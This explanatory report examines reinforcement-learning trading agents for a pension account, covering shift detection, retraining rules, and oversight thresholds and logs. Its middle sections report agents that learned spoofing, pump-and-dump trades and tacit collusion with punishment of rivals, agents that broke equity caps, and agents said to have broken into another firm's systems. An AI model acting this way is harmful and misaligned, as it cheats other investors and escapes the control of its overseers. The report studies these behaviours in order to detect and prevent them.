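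A program can give faster warnings by checking every morning whether volatility, correlations and the agent's other inputs fall within the range of the training data. This catches unfamiliar inputs at once and rising correlations within days or weeks, but it doesn't detect a signal that has stopped working and still looks normal. For losses caused by other funds' sales, the best early signs are probably rising trading costs and losses that the agent's usual risk factors don't explain.

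### The price of a faster alarm

A jump in volatility is the easiest market shift to detect, but detecting it faster still means more false alarms. One simple detector calculates the square root of the average squared daily share return over the last three days. The table assumes normally distributed returns with a daily volatility of 1% in calm markets and 2.5% in a crisis. The last column shows the detector's results for the S&P 500 after its peak on 19 February 2020.

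| Alarm threshold | False alarms in calm markets | Chance of an alarm on the third day of a crisis | Alarm in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 12 or 13 days a year | 74% | 24 February |
| 2.1% | One day a year | 55% | 25 February |
| 2.5% | One day in ten years | 41% | 25 February |

Real markets, with their more frequent extreme days, would produce more false alarms than this.

If the example account responds to a false alarm by cutting equity from 70% to 40% for a month and then restoring it, it pays EUR 60,000 in trading costs and gives up about EUR 100,000 in expected return. With the lowest threshold, the 12 or 13 alarm days might form six separate episodes a year, which would cost nearly EUR 1 million and keep the account at its 40% equity minimum for about half the time.

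### Nine trading days in 2020

Suppose the account held 70% in equity and 30% in bonds at the close on 19 February 2020, and the agent used the lowest threshold. The agent takes three days to detect the crisis, then six more to cut equity to 40% because of the 5% turnover cap. The table uses S&P 500 closing prices for the equity fund, holds bond prices flat and leaves out trading costs.

| Date | S&P 500 close | Equity weight after trading | Account, EUR million |
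|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | 3,386.15 | 70.0% | 100.0 |
| 20 February | 3,373.23 | 69.9% | 99.7 |
| 21 February | 3,337.75 | 69.7% | 99.0 |
| 24 February | 3,225.89 | 69.0% | 96.7 |
| 25 February | 3,128.21 | 63.3% | 94.7 |
| 26 February | 3,116.39 | 58.2% | 94.4 |
| 27 February | 2,978.76 | 52.1% | 92.0 |
| 28 February | 2,954.22 | 46.9% | 91.6 |
| 2 March | 3,090.23 | 43.0% | 93.6 |
| 3 March | 3,003.37 | 40.0% | 92.5 |

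The account lost EUR 7.5 million over the nine days. With 40% in equity from the start, it would have lost EUR 4.6 million, so the delay cost EUR 2.9 million. If the agent had never sold, the account would have lost EUR 7.9 million, so selling had saved only EUR 0.4 million by 3 March.

The selling reduced losses later. At the market's low on 23 March, the account would have been down EUR 17.2 million, assuming the agent kept buying shares to stay at the 40% floor, compared with EUR 23.7 million if it had never sold. Either way, the account would have hit the mandate's 15% halt, on 16 March with the selling and on 12 March without it. An account that already held 40% in shares on 19 February would have lost EUR 14.6 million and narrowly avoided the halt.

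A more sensitive alarm helped only a little here. With the 2.1% threshold, the agent would have started selling one day later and been about EUR 0.1 million worse off once both versions had reached 40%. Lifting the turnover cap for sales that reduce risk would have helped more. Selling EUR 27 million of shares on 25 February would have left the account EUR 0.7 million better off on 3 March, as long as the large order didn't push the price down much.

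The same detector would have done harm in August 2007, because its three days of recognition would have ended on the evening of 9 August, just before the rebound. No one can tell from prices alone whether a fall will continue, so the trustees have to decide how much to pay for protection that sometimes turns out to be a mistake.

### Training on generated shocks

A developer can try to prepare the agent for crises that its history doesn't contain. *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout* (Bendatu and Lu, February 2026) does this with a form of stress test. For each training day, the program searches for earlier days with similar economic conditions, such as an oil shock combined with geopolitical tension. It uses those days to build a set of possible next-day returns for all assets together, so that assets which fall together in such conditions also do so in the scenarios.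 The reward is the average result over the scenarios, minus a penalty for the worst ones and for trading.

This creates a mismatch. Suppose the scenarios show a 5% fall, but shares actually rose by 1% that day. The reward reflects the fall, while the next state in the training data comes from a market in which it never happened. The critic, which predicts future rewards, then learns from two stories that don't fit together. Bendatu and Lu therefore compute a second, imagined next state from the average scenario and train the critic on a mixture:

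target = r + γ[(1 − β)V(actual next state) + βV(imagined next state)]

Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor, V the critic's prediction, and β a number between 0 and 1.

Training used data from 2009 to 2017, validation used 2018 and 2019, and testing covered 2020 to 2023 on 31 groups of 10 to 20 US shares or funds. On a group of broad market and sector funds, the method raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.49 for an ordinary PPO agent to 1.00 and cut the maximum drawdown from 37% to 18%. Holding equal weights gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.51 and a drawdown of 37%. For the most volatile shares, the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.78 and the drawdown fell from 42% to 24%.

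These are large improvements, but the method had no suitable scenarios for March 2020, the crisis that matters most for the example account. Its detector correctly flagged that month as unlike anything in the training data, but the program had no similar shock to draw on, so it resampled ordinary history instead. The agent still lost less than the others, so its general caution probably helped more than any scenario resembling a pandemic.

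The results also depend heavily on β. On the volatile shares, the Sharpe ratio was 0.78 with β = 0.5, but 0.53 with 0.25 and 0.52 with 0.75, both worse than the ordinary PPO agent. Bendatu and Lu derive the best β from how far the scenarios differ from actual returns and how widely they vary. These two quantities change in a new crisis, so a developer can't be confident that the β that worked best before will still work.

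### Learning when to ignore a forecast

MohammadpourAzari and colleagues designed their controller after their signal had failed on the 82 stocks. The controller chooses between following a forecast, betting against it, and holding a "safe" portfolio that ignores it. It raises the probability of whichever choice has recently earned more, but always keeps some probability on the others so that it can still switch to them.

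A separate gate tests whether the evidence for each bet is good enough to act on. It uses up to the last 50 results and requires at least 25. On average, those results must beat the safe portfolio by more than 1.645 standard errors. Otherwise the money goes to the safe portfolio. The controller also reserves enough capacity to cover the largest possible loss on every open bet, and it cannot use 80% of the capital. In the example account, that would leave EUR 20 million for bets on the forecast.

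The gate is slow because each bet runs for five trading days before its result counts. If a forecast's average result suddenly drops from half a standard deviation above zero to half a standard deviation below, the gate closes after about 13 bad results, which takes about 17 trading days. The bets also overlap, so consecutive results resemble one another. MohammadpourAzari and colleagues acknowledge that the gate's nominal 5% error rate is therefore not guaranteed.

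The controller limited the damage from a bad signal. Over more than eight years, the account never strayed more than 0.16% from the safe portfolio, which is "safe" only in that it ignores the forecast. That portfolio was always fully invested in shares, and a version of it fell by 37% at its worst. The method therefore protects a pension fund from a misleading forecast but not from a falling market. The researchers built and tested the controller after seeing the 82 stocks' returns, so they treat its results as exploratory.

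### Planning before each trade

A third approach adjusts the policy while it is in use. *Plan Before You Trade* (Go, Deb and Banerjee, 2026) describes one such method, FinPILOT. Before each trade, a separate forecasting program predicts prices for the next 50 trading days. FinPILOT creates several versions of that forecast by adding typical forecasting errors, and calculates what the policy would earn in each. It then changes the policy's parameters to raise the average result minus a penalty for results below that average. The agent makes one trade, and the process repeats the next day from the changed parameters.

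Go and colleagues tested FinPILOT with five learning algorithms on Dow Jones shares and on currencies, using 2023, 2024 and 2025 as separate test years. It improved the total return in 28 of the 30 combinations of algorithm, market and year, and the Sharpe ratio in 27. For a PPO agent on Dow shares, the average annual return rose from 13.4% to 23.6%, compared with 14.7% for buying and holding the shares.

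On Dow shares, the maximum drawdown got worse for all five algorithms, rising from an average of 10.5% to 12.0%. A trustee who wants protection in a crisis might reject the method for this reason alone. Larger adjustments helped when the forecasts were informative and hurt when they were weak, as with Dow shares in 2024. This is a serious problem under distribution shift because the forecaster learned from the same outdated market data as the agent. The test years include the sharp sell-off of April 2025 but no long bear market. The method also assumes that the agent's trades don't move prices, so it wouldn't help in a week like the one in August 2007.

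### Penalizing risk in training

An agent trained with a risk penalty in its reward can learn only from what its training data contain, though developers often hope the penalty will protect it in a crisis. *MARS* (2025), a system of several agents with different attitudes to risk, reports significantly lower drawdowns and volatility in tests that include financial crises, with competitive returns. Bendatu and Lu also trained a PPO agent with a penalty for large losses, using resampled past returns, but on the market and sector funds its Sharpe ratio (0.50) and maximum drawdown (36.5%) were almost the same as those of the agent without the penalty.

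Better inputs seem to help a little. Rayan Ayari trained agents with a reward based on expected shortfall (CVaR) and tested them on 1,000 random portfolios of 30 large US shares in the four quarters of 2022. Some agents also received the returns of standard risk factors, such as those for company size or momentum. According to Zeppelin University's *We congratulate Rayan Ayari for his paper published in Quantitative Finance* (2025), these inputs improved the maximum drawdown by 0.71% compared with agents without them (p = 0.02). CVaR improved by 0.08%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09). All 1,000 portfolios went through the same year, in which shares fell gradually as interest rates rose, so the test gives little evidence of how the agents would handle a crash like that of March 2020.

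An agent may also fail to act on a warning. In *FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (2026), a language model scanned financial news for signs of trouble, but a standard agent traded on price momentum instead of the model's signals. Yıldız and colleagues built the current regime's limits into their agents' training, but the agents still broke the equity cap on a quarter of crisis days.

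### Retraining on recent data

When a market changes, developers can retrain the agent on new data. This works best when the change is lasting and they have enough data from after it. A year of returns is too little for many purposes. For example, if a share's volatility is 16% a year, an estimate of its average annual return from one year of data has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

With a risk aversion of 2.6, the power-utility formula gives a 60% allocation to shares if they are expected to beat bonds by 4% a year. An agent that learned only from a year in which shares beat bonds by 12% would calculate an allocation of 180% and hold the 70% cap. If it learned only from a year in which shares trailed bonds, it would hold the 40% floor. Retraining the agent each year on only that year's data would make it buy shares after good years and sell them after bad ones.

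Training on a longer history gives steadier results but gives recent conditions less weight. The market fall from 20 February to 23 March 2020 took 23 trading days, or 9% of a one-year training set and 0.9% of a ten-year one. Retraining on recent data alone can also erase what the network had learned about older crises. Developers can reduce this by keeping those crises in the training set and testing each new version on them.

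Retraining is also too slow for a crash. An agent retrained at the market low on 23 March 2020 and then tested in three months of paper trading would have been ready after shares had risen by about 40%. For sudden changes, developers need a fallback they have already tested, such as a fixed rule that moves the account to the benchmark's weights when an alarm sounds.

### When retraining requires new tests

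Under EU rules, a firm must retest a trading algorithm after every material change. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of the algorithm. It lists "retraining or modifying machine learning components" among the changes after which firms should consider retesting. ESMA doesn't say that every retraining is material, but retraining a policy nearly always alters its behaviour somewhere, so a firm that skips the tests would need a good explanation.

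Firms must also approve, timestamp and record each material change. Article 11 of RTS 6 (the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2016) requires someone designated by senior management to review the change before it goes live.

ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose developers update the example account's agent every week and retest it only if an update changes its average equity weight by more than 2 percentage points. If each update raises the weight by 0.4 points, none triggers a test, but after 25 weeks the agent holds an extra 10 percentage points of the account, or EUR 10 million, in shares.

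Developers can fix this by comparing each new version with the last one that passed the full tests, instead of last week's. They can keep a fixed set of market situations, including several days from March 2020, and run every new version on all of them. In this example, the total change would exceed 2 points in the sixth week. A version that holds more shares in crises and fewer in calm markets can leave the average unchanged, so the comparison should also have a separate threshold for the crisis days.

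FinPILOT is an extreme case of the same question because it changes the policy before every trade, about 250 times a year. A firm can't repeat months of tests each day. It could instead test the adjustment procedure as a whole, limit how far the parameters may move from the tested version, and return to that version when they reach the limit. New Bank of England rules make British banks rerun performance tests on models that recalibrate dynamically. Nomura's head of algorithmic trading model risk said in WatersTechnology's *BoE model risk rule may drive real-time monitoring of AI* that this might require monitoring closer to real time.

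## When profit-seeking leads to manipulation or collusion

An agent can stay within every limit in its mandate and still break market abuse law, which mainly bans trading on inside information and manipulating prices. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order can count as manipulation if it is likely to give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. One well-known form is spoofing, in which a trader places orders to create a false impression of demand and cancels them before anyone can accept them.

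None of the rewards described earlier contains these limits. A gain of EUR 10,000 raises an agent's log return by the same amount whether it comes from moving a price or from a good forecast. Pre-trade checks catch little manipulation, because every order in a manipulative sequence can have a normal size and price.

### Profiting from one's own price impact

Learned manipulation has appeared in simulations for about a decade. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, describe two early examples. In 2016 Martínez-Miranda and colleagues gave an agent a choice of honest and manipulative actions and studied when the manipulative ones were profitable. In 2020 Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which improves strategies by trial and selection, and it produced a pump-and-dump strategy of pushing up a price and then selling to trend-following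 traders. In 2022 David Byrd reported that an agent trained only for profit in a simulated market discovered spoofing by itself. In 2023 Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas found that a learning market maker manipulates the order book more often if it tolerates more inventory risk.

Tsaknaki and colleagues gave their agent no manipulative actions to pick from and no trend-followers to fool. It could profit only from its own effect on the price. In their model, each trade v, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, moves the market price S permanently:

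S_t = S_{t−1} + f(v_t) + σξ_t, where f(v) = θ sign(v)|v|^δ

Here ξ is random noise and σ is volatility. The agent also pays a temporary cost, because its trade goes through at S_{t−1} + κv_t. It has to start and finish with no holdings, which makes every session a round trip. Its expected profit is:

−Σ f(v_t)(v_{t+1} + … + v_T) − κΣv_t²

The first part of the formula is the effect of each price move on later trades, and the second is the temporary cost. If a trade of twice the size moves the price twice as much (δ = 1), the formula simplifies to (θ/2 − κ)Σv_t². In the experiment κ was three times θ, so with δ = 1 every round trip would have lost money on average.

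A profit is possible when δ is below 1, because large trades then move the price less per share than small ones. A trader may therefore be able to push the price further in one direction than the closing trades push it back. The round trip is profitable if this difference exceeds the temporary costs. The researchers set δ at 0.1, an extreme value at which doubling a trade increases its lasting effect on the price by only 7%.

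The agent trained on 500 simulated sessions and observed only the time, its holdings and the price. The researchers compared it with a model-based method that knew the correct formula but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from simulated orders. The table shows the average profit per session in new simulations, in ten-thousandths of the model's currency unit.

| Volatility | Learning agent, 500 sessions | Model-based, 500 orders | Model-based, 5,000 orders |
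|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.0020) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |
| Intermediate (0.0030) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| High (0.0168) | 11, with a standard error of 14 | −5,942 | −4,082 |

At intermediate volatility, the agent beat the model-based method even when that method had ten times as much data. At low volatility, the model-based method won because 5,000 orders gave it good enough estimates. At high volatility, no method made a profit distinguishable from zero, including a benchmark that used the true parameters.

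The high figure comes from Microsoft's share price and is the volatility over a whole order lasting 0.39 days, but the simulation applies it at each of 21 steps. Spread over those steps, it would be about 0.0037, close to the intermediate level, so the result at the high level may not mean that the strategy would fail in real markets. An agent can also mislead other traders without making money, so a lack of profit doesn't show that it behaved lawfully.

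Other features of the experiment make manipulation look easier than it is. The model has no commission and no gap between buying and selling prices. The reward printed in the paper also adds the price of whatever the agent buys instead of subtracting it, which encourages the agent to keep buying until it has to close its position. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first, which is equally profitable in this symmetric model. The agent may therefore have found its trades because its reward favored buying, and an agent rewarded with its actual profit might not find them.

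### Two routes to collusion

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, July 2025) describes simulated markets in which learning agents earned more than they would have under competition, though they had no agreement and no way to communicate. Each agent knew an asset's true value before the rest of the market and wanted to buy when the price was too low, but heavy buying by one agent raised the price for all.

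Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, give figures for a simple version of this market with two traders. Under competition, each orders 0.71 units per unit of mispricing. In a cartel, each would order 0.53 and earn 12.5% more. Either member could earn still more by ordering extra while the other held back, so the cartel holds only if something stops both from doing this.

Agents may sustain collusion by punishing those that trade too aggressively. Each agent sees the previous period's price, and an unusually large move suggests that someone did so. The agents then all trade aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profit. Dou and colleagues found this behaviour when there was little random trading and when many investors paid no attention to short-term news. With more random trading, the agents can't tell a rival's order from noise, so the threat of punishment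 no longer deters them.

The other possibility is a learning error that all the agents share. The agents use Q-learning. Leaving out the value of future states, it updates its estimate of an action's value like this:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest result

Suppose aggressive trading earns 10 on average, cautious trading earns 8, and the learning rate α is 0.1. One unlucky result of −30 cuts the agent's estimate for aggressive trading from 10 to 6. The agent switches to cautious trading and stops getting the results that would correct the estimate. A lucky result of +50 raises the estimate to 14, but the agent keeps trading aggressively, and later results bring the estimate back down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. If every agent gives up aggressive trading this way, they all earn more than they would under competition.

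Dou and colleagues call these two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". More random trading weakens the first and strengthens the second. Both harm other investors by making the market less liquid and prices less informative.

### Tests for punishment

Because high profits can't show which mechanism is at work, Tran and Yu copy a running market, including its future random numbers, and force one agent in the copy to trade more aggressively for one period. If the rival then behaves differently in the copy than in the original, it must be responding to that trade.

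Their Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to the cartel's level, yet when one agent deviated, its rival didn't react at all. The deviating agent gained 23% of a normal period's competitive profit. Agents that ignored the future, and so couldn't be deterred by punishment, held back their trading even more. The effect disappeared when the agents also learned from actions they had not taken, which suggests that a learning error caused it. With very little noise, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable. The basic market in these tests has no investors who ignore short-term news, so the result doesn't rule out punishment in the conditions where Dou and colleagues found it.

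A small language model produced an even clearer case of high profits without collusion. After training against copies of itself, it always ordered exactly the value stated in its prompt. This earned it 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel member would earn. It traded the same way when it had no rival.

Punishment is easier to find among agents that set prices for goods. Tran and Yu's Q-learners responded to a rival's price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large. Frick (2026) reports in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that pricing algorithms can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of his simulations, learned punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable.

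Two studies from 2026 look at order execution, which is closer to what firms already automate. Both use a game in which two agents must each sell 100 units of the same asset over ten periods. Each sale lowers the price for both agents, so competition makes them sell too fast.

*Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, May 2026) found that agents stayed near the competitive outcome when they observed only the current price, their holdings and the time. When they also observed earlier prices and their own earlier trades, they often sold more slowly, and both had lower selling costs. With the study's parameters, even perfect cooperation would cut the cost of selling by only about 5%. The researchers didn't test whether the agents punished each other for not cooperating, so the results show high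 profits but don't establish collusion.

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* ran that test in October with ten pairs of agents trained by PPO. The researchers forced one agent to make a different first trade, which would have paid off if the other had carried on as before. Instead, the other agent sold faster. In all 10,000 paired cases, this cost the first agent more than it had gained. The punishing agent lost almost nothing by responding this way, though it could have earned more by punishing less.

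This is good evidence of collusion in the economic sense, at least for the one deviation the researchers tested. But they set random price movements to practically zero, so any unexpected change in price revealed the rival's trade. In a real market, an agent would have to distinguish that trade from those of thousands of other investors.

### Evidence from real markets

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues say their agents do not have. The dispute is partly about a word, since other investors get worse prices whatever the behavior is called. But the word matters in court because, as Dou and colleagues point out, antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, so collusion between agents largely escapes enforcement.

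A more serious objection is that the simulated markets are small and stable, with a few agents meeting thousands of times under rules that never change. Dou and colleagues gave all their agents the same algorithm and settings, and described the study as a proof of concept. A review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), had already noted that some findings of collusion by Q-learning don't hold when noise is added. The number of rounds also matters. Frick's 50,000 periods would take 200 years for an agent that trades once a day, but about 14 hours for one that trades every second. Collusion learned in live trading is therefore much more plausible among high-speed traders than among pension accounts.

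Firms could reach similar behaviour sooner if they bought their agents from the same supplier or trained them on the same data. This is a reason to ask suppliers how many clients use the same policy, though nobody has shown that sharing a supplier or data leads to collusion in practice.

Human traders have colluded in real markets. Dou and colleagues cite several studies of this, including Christie and Schultz's 1994 work on Nasdaq dealers. The evidence for learning agents is indirect. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas compared their model with Nasdaq order data and concluded that conditions there would let an algorithm learn to manipulate the order book. According to Dou and colleagues, Gary Gensler, as chair of the SEC, said that high-frequency trading machines were already cooperating without human input. Neither the Nasdaq comparison nor Gensler's remark documents a learning agent that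 manipulated prices or colluded in live trading.

### When nobody intended the trade

US law on derivatives defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. If an agent has learned that quickly cancelling orders increases its reward, it is unclear whose intent a court should examine. Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, writes in his article series *Agentic AI and securities law* that manipulation doctrine "has always been built around an actor whose intent is to mislead". In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, he asks whether anything could replace proof of intent when no person is behind a financial crime. The title refers to an attack in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without human instruction.

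People still choose the reward, read the test results and decide whether to keep an agent running. A court could find intent if a developer saw that an agent was spoofing and left it on. But a developer who never checked for spoofing would be harder to convict, so a rule based only on intent gives firms a reason not to monitor their agents.

One solution is to hold a firm liable for whatever its agent does. The victim or regulator then doesn't have to prove intent, and the firm has a strong reason to test for manipulation. But a careful firm is then as liable for an accident as a reckless one. Holding firms liable only when they fail to take reasonable precautions avoids this, though regulators then have to specify which tests are enough. Neither rule works well for collusion, because each firm can truthfully say that it trained its agent alone.

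Another solution is to judge trades by their effects, as EU law already does in part. The Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that are likely to mislead, whatever the trader intended, although member states don't have to make manipulation a crime unless it is serious and intentional. Every large order moves the price, so an effects standard has to separate manipulation from ordinary trading. For collusion it also needs a competitive benchmark, which researchers can calculate in a simulation but nobody knows for a real market. Even with a benchmark, a regulator could mistake a shared learning error for a cartel enforced by threats and wrongly fine the firms.

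Developers can also try to prevent the behaviour in training. Byrd trained a program to recognize spoofing and used it to adjust his agent's rewards. The agent stayed profitable and avoided spoofing, although spoofing would have earned more. This works only for behaviour that the recognizer was given examples of. For collusion, Koulouris and Campajola describe a 2026 method by Sivachandran and Paleja that penalizes an agent for changing its behaviour in response to past events, and adds artificial examples of deviations that go unpunished. It reduced collusion in games about prices and quantities. The method would be awkward to use in trading, where an agent has good reasons to respond to past prices, and it isn't designed to correct the learning errors that Tran and Yu found.

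Outright bans are more reliable where the agent doesn't need the forbidden action. An agent that can't cancel orders can't spoof, and one that can't reverse a trade for several days can't make quick round trips. The ban on reversing trades needs an exception for trades that reduce a breach.

These solutions work best in combination. Firms should ban actions their agents don't need, and the law should hold firms responsible for failing to test the actions they still allow. Detecting collusion also requires a regulator that can see many firms' orders at once. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose in *The Agentic Regulator* that regulators run their own agents to look for collusive patterns across the sector.

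### What this means for the example account

The example account's agent trades two broad funds once a day, so it has little opportunity to profit from its own price impact. By a common rule of thumb, an order's effect on the price is roughly the daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's share of daily trading. If investors trade EUR 5 billion a day in the shares that the equity fund holds, and daily volatility is 1%, a EUR 5 million order moves the price by about 0.03%. Buying and then selling costs 0.1%, so the agent would lose money even if the price did not fall back at all before it sold.

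The same order in a small market with EUR 50 million of daily trading would move the price by about 0.3%, which could make manipulation profitable. The effect is also larger when many accounts use the same agent. If 200 clients of one supplier each bought EUR 5 million of the equity fund at the same time, they would move its price by about 0.45%.

The example account needs attention because the agent trades shortly before the close and its reward depends on closing prices. If a EUR 5 million purchase lifts the closing price by 0.03%, the account's EUR 65 million in shares gains about EUR 19,500 on paper, while the trades cost EUR 5,000. The gain disappears if the price falls back the next day, so the agent benefits only if scoring stops before then, such as on the last day of a training episode. The Market Abuse Regulation specifically lists trades at the close that mislead investors as manipulation.

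The agent is unlikely to learn this from live trading, because it would take about 17 years of daily trades to distinguish a 0.03% effect from ordinary price movements. But it could learn this in a simulator that includes price impact. Developers can remove the incentive by valuing the account at the next day's average price. They can also test the finished agent in a simulator where shares and bonds have equal expected returns, no signal predicts prices, and the agent's orders move prices. If the agent consistently makes money there, the profit comes from its price impact.

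Trustees should also ask who places the individual orders. The asset manager or its broker may use a separate learning agent that splits the EUR 5 million into small orders and can cancel them. Spoofing is a more realistic concern for that agent than for one that only sets target weights.

The account is more likely to be a victim of collusion than a participant. In simulations by Dou and colleagues, the colluding agents made their extra profit from investors who traded at random or ignored short-term news, and a pension fund that rebalances on a schedule looks much like one of them. The harm would show up as higher trading costs. If the agent used its full turnover allowance every day, an extra cost of 0.01% of the value of each trade would add up to EUR 250,000 a year. Higher costs wouldn't prove collusion, but the trustees could respond by having the agent trade less often or at other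 times of day.

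## Overseeing and stopping an agent that trades without approval

A fast trading program can do great damage before anyone reads the first alert. Knight Capital's faulty order router cost the firm about USD 10 million a minute while it ran on 1 August 2012. The agent in the example account trades once a day, so a person has time to read every decision. But a few months of returns are too few to tell whether those decisions are good. Even a skilled agent needs about six years of live results for a 50% chance that they can be distinguished from luck.

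When an agent trades quickly, its overseers depend on automatic limits that take effect before a person can intervene. If the agent is slow, they can check that each decision came from the approved policy, used correct data and stayed within the mandate.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

A firm could have a person approve every trade. For the example account, this means about 250 decisions a year, each made in the short time before the market closes. The approver needs to see the agent's inputs and proposed trade, and needs an independent way to judge the trade. Approvers usually lack an independent way to judge, because someone who could reliably tell the agent's good trades from its bad ones would have little need for the agent. If the agent makes a serious error on 1% of days, an approver who clicks "yes" without reading is right 99% of the time, and some approvers would probably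 start doing this after a few months. Approval makes more sense for exceptions, such as the first weeks of live trading or a day when the agent's inputs are outside the range it trained on.

Under supervision, the agent trades by itself and a person can step in. This requires an alert that reaches someone on duty, a supervisor with the authority to stop the agent without asking anyone, a switch that the supervisor can reach, and enough time to react. The example account can trade at most EUR 5 million a day, so a wrong trade of that size loses EUR 50,000 if shares then move by 1% relative to bonds. A supervisor who reacts the next morning is usually quick enough.

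Reviewing trades afterwards suits an execution agent that places thousands of small orders, because nobody could follow them one by one. Reviewers can compare average costs and examine the outliers. They need complete records, and the agent's limits must be tight enough that the firm can bear whatever happens between reviews.

For the example account, it is sensible to combine daily supervision with a monthly review and require approval only for exceptions. American brokers are not bound by a fixed rule on this. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms consider where agents need a "human in the loop", but leaves the choice to them.

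### Logs and explanations

A good decision log lets someone else repeat the decision. Each day it should record:

- the agent's inputs and when they arrived
- the version of the policy and the risk estimate
- the weights the agent requested and the weights the pre-trade check allowed
- the orders, the prices at which they went through, and any alerts
- who responded to each alert, and how

A separate program should write the log to storage that neither the agent nor its developers can edit.

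Every morning, another computer can feed the previous day's inputs into a locked copy of the approved policy. If the copy's output differs from the logged request by more than rounding error, someone has changed the policy, the data or the software. The agent shouldn't trade until staff know which one changed.

Explaining a decision is harder. Suppose the agent cuts equity from 65% to 60% on a day when volatility rises and share prices lose momentum. A developer can rerun the policy with only one input changed. The new volatility alone produces a cut of 4 percentage points, and the new momentum alone produces a cut of 3. These add up to 7 points, but the actual cut was 5 because the two effects overlap. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the 5 points between the inputs by averaging each input's effect over the orders in which they could have changed. Volatility adds 4 points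 if it changes first and 2 if it changes second, so its share is 3 points and momentum's is 2.

The numbers now add up, but they only describe how the policy responded to its inputs and can't show that cutting equity was wise. The method can also test the policy on days that could never happen, such as one with record expected volatility and no price movement, where its output means little. Explanations are most useful for finding faults. If one shows that half of an allocation depends on an empty data field, a supervisor has reason to stop the agent without needing a theory of markets.

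### Where the returns came from

A supervisor can also split the agent's return into a part that came from its average holdings and a part that came from changing them. Let E_t be the equity weight on day t and x_t the return of shares minus the return of bonds. Ignoring cash and costs, the account's return above its 60/40 benchmark over T days is approximately:

Σ(E_t − 0.6)x_t = T(Ē − 0.6)x̄ + Σ(E_t − Ē)(x_t − x̄)

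Ē and x̄ are the averages over the period. The first term on the right is what the account would have gained by holding its average equity weight throughout, and the second is the gain from timing.

Suppose that in one year the agent beats the benchmark by 0.8 percentage points before costs. It held 65% in shares on average, and shares beat bonds by 10 points. The higher equity weight explains 0.5 points and timing explains the other 0.3. The agent traded 0.8% of the account on an average day, which cost 0.2 points over the year. After costs, its daily decisions earned 0.1 points, or EUR 100,000, more than a fixed 65/35 portfolio would have. One year is far too short to show whether that gain came from skill, but trustees can use the calculation to avoid paying for an agent that mostly just holds more shares.

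### Thresholds for the example account

People learn to ignore a threshold that triggers too often. The values below are a starting point for the example account, and the agent's developers should adjust them based on its test results.

| What to watch | A person investigates | The agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of yesterday's decision | | Any difference beyond rounding |
| Prices | More than 0.5% from a second source | More than 1% from it, or missing |
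| Equity weight | Above 69% or below 41% for five days | Outside 40–70% because of a trade |
| One-day VaR | Above 1.8% of the account | Above 2% and the agent asks for more risk |
| Corrections by the pre-trade check | 3 days in 20 | 10 days in 20 |
| Losses larger than that day's VaR | 5 days in 250 | 10 days in 250 |
| Average cost of the last 100 orders | Above 0.07% | Above 0.10% |
| Drawdown | 10% | 15% |

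If the agent needed correcting on 1% of days in testing, chance alone would produce three corrections, enough to trigger the alert, in about one 20-day period in 1,000. If the rate has risen to 20%, the alert has a 79% chance of sounding within 20 days. An accurate VaR model will have five or more excess losses in about one year in nine, and ten or more in about one year in 4,000. These odds assume that days are independent, but bad days cluster in real markets, so false alarms will be more common.

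It is easier to judge how close an account is to a limit when the distance is given as a market move. An account with 60% in shares and a daily volatility of 1.2% breaches its VaR limit if volatility rises to 1.43%, which can happen within days. The account's current VaR of 1.7% sounds comfortable when it is reported alone.

### Warnings that did not reach the right person

The best-documented failures of oversight in automated trading came from a missed software update, a typing error and an employee's changes to investment models. None involved reinforcement learning, and in each case the firm had some warning.

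According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a Knight technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, which left old code in place. Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old code in an error message. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

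Soon after the open, senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up in an account with a USD 2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no automatic alerts and couldn't block orders. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the problem while the router kept trading.

A Citigroup trader received more warnings than anyone could use when placing a mistaken order on 2 May 2022. The trader, at the bank's London-based broker, wanted to sell USD 58 million of shares but typed the amount into the wrong field and created a basket worth USD 444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that a single window listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling, and that the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Automatic blocks stopped USD 255 billion of the basket, but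 the other USD 189 billion went to an algorithm that began selling it in pieces. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. By then the algorithm had sold USD 1.4 billion of shares, an index of continental European shares had fallen by 4%, and Citigroup had lost USD 48 million.

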